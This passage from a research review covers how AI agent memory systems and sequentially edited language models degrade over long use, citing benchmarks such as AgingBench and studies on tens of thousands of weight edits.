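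In the long-run test, the agent worked through a sequence of tasks without resetting its memory. According to the abstract, UMEM maintains "a monotonic growth curve", but according to the stability section, it degrades more slowly than competing methods, which is a more modest result. In a separate run of ten passes through the household tasks, UMEM's success rate fluctuated from pass to pass, while its cumulative rate rose.

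A cumulative rate can hide a late decline because it averages all results so far. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its first 900 tasks and 50% of the next 100 still has a cumulative rate of 77%. Repeated passes also let an agent benefit from remembering particular tasks. UMEM seems to slow the decline, but a fixed test on new tasks after each pass would show more clearly whether UMEM prevents it.

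### Long sequences of edits

Editing many facts in a model's weights can damage the model even if the developer wants every edit. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) tested several editing methods over 10,000 edits, measuring the model's general language understanding along the way. Methods that ignored earlier edits caused substantial damage within a few hundred edits. Methods that limited interference with earlier edits lasted longer but could still damage the model after thousands. Methods designed to give the same result as making all the edits at once remained stable. Damage closely followed growth in the size of the edited weights, so a developer could monitor this growth as an early warning.

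*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) likewise found that earlier methods had lost much of their editing performance after 4,000 edits to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Performance can drop much sooner when the edits concern the same subject. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), a method designed for such edits scored 67.3% on Llama 3.1 8B after 20 edits and 59.2% after 40.

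But models don't always decline as edits accumulate. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tested models on the later half of a sequence of edits, with and without the earlier edits. For methods that share a particular form of normalisation, the earlier edits made later ones more stable. The number of edits a model can tolerate therefore depends heavily on the method, and results from 20 or 100 edits are weak evidence of what happens after 10,000. These tests measure whether a model keeps its edits and abilities, not whether it can recognise a false edit.

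### Tests of months of use

Most benchmarks can't detect such changes. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) points out that they use short tasks in small, closed settings. Each task typically starts afresh, so an error can't affect later tasks. Even a benchmark with several sessions may end during the early improvement.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) describes AgingBench, which simulates 50 to 200 sessions with agents whose weights stay fixed. It tests ten memory systems and distinguishes several kinds of failure. The table shows three of the systems after 50 sessions, all using the model GPT-6-luna.

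| Memory system | Facts missing from the store | Drop in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the full history | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| Notes managed by the model | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Summary rewritten to a fixed length | 97% | 17 points | 4% |

A single accuracy score would hide these differences. When the agent searches its full history, every entry is still stored, but similar entries crowd the right one out of the search results. When this happened with GPT-4o-mini, an older model, the agent rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave another person's value.

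Zhu and colleagues locate the source of a failure by asking the agent the same questions three times, first with its normal memory, then with a perfect search of its own store, and finally with the relevant passages from the original history. If accuracy were 55%, 80% and 95% respectively, search would account for 25 points of error, writing to memory for 15, and the model's use of correct evidence for 5. Partway through some runs, they also replaced the model that maintains the memory, and they compared these runs with others that kept the original model. In the worst case, the replacement caused the loss of an additional 64% of stored facts, so an upgrade needs its own regression test.

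*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests agents on histories spanning one week to three months. Performance generally fell as the histories grew longer, and agents often relied on outdated memories in ways that ordinary accuracy scores missed. Records of real use are rarer, but *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes months of work by coding agents on a single project. In three consecutive sessions, the agent proposed building a component that already existed, although the design documents were in its input each time. One project can't establish how common this is, but it shows that such failures happen outside simulations.

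### How far the small simulations carry over

Kongsilp's models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and larger models may judge their own work better. But Asadolahi and colleagues found that larger models still approve many of their own wrong answers. The decline of GPT-5.5's text memory also makes it unlikely that greater ability alone will solve the problem, although rewriting text differs from training weights.

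The skill that Kongsilp measured was also unusually narrow. Nearly all the improvement in WebShop came from learning to complete a purchase, and the quality of the purchases hardly changed. A few lessons could teach this habit or destroy it. A system that trains on thousands of varied lessons each night would probably be less sensitive to one mistake, but a bias shared by many lessons could still harm it.

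The simulated users are the least certain part. Kongsilp decided how often they gave up politely, and a language model wrote their words. Real customers may complain more directly or return a bad purchase, which would give the system better evidence. But the research on user corrections suggested that they may be less discriminating than simulated users. The problem in τ²-bench is more likely to carry over to real use, because real customers often can't check a company's records either.

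The timing of these declines is therefore a poor predictor of when a commercial assistant would get worse. To find out, a developer would need to run the assistant's own update process, with its real mix of tasks and feedback, well past the point where its scores first level off.
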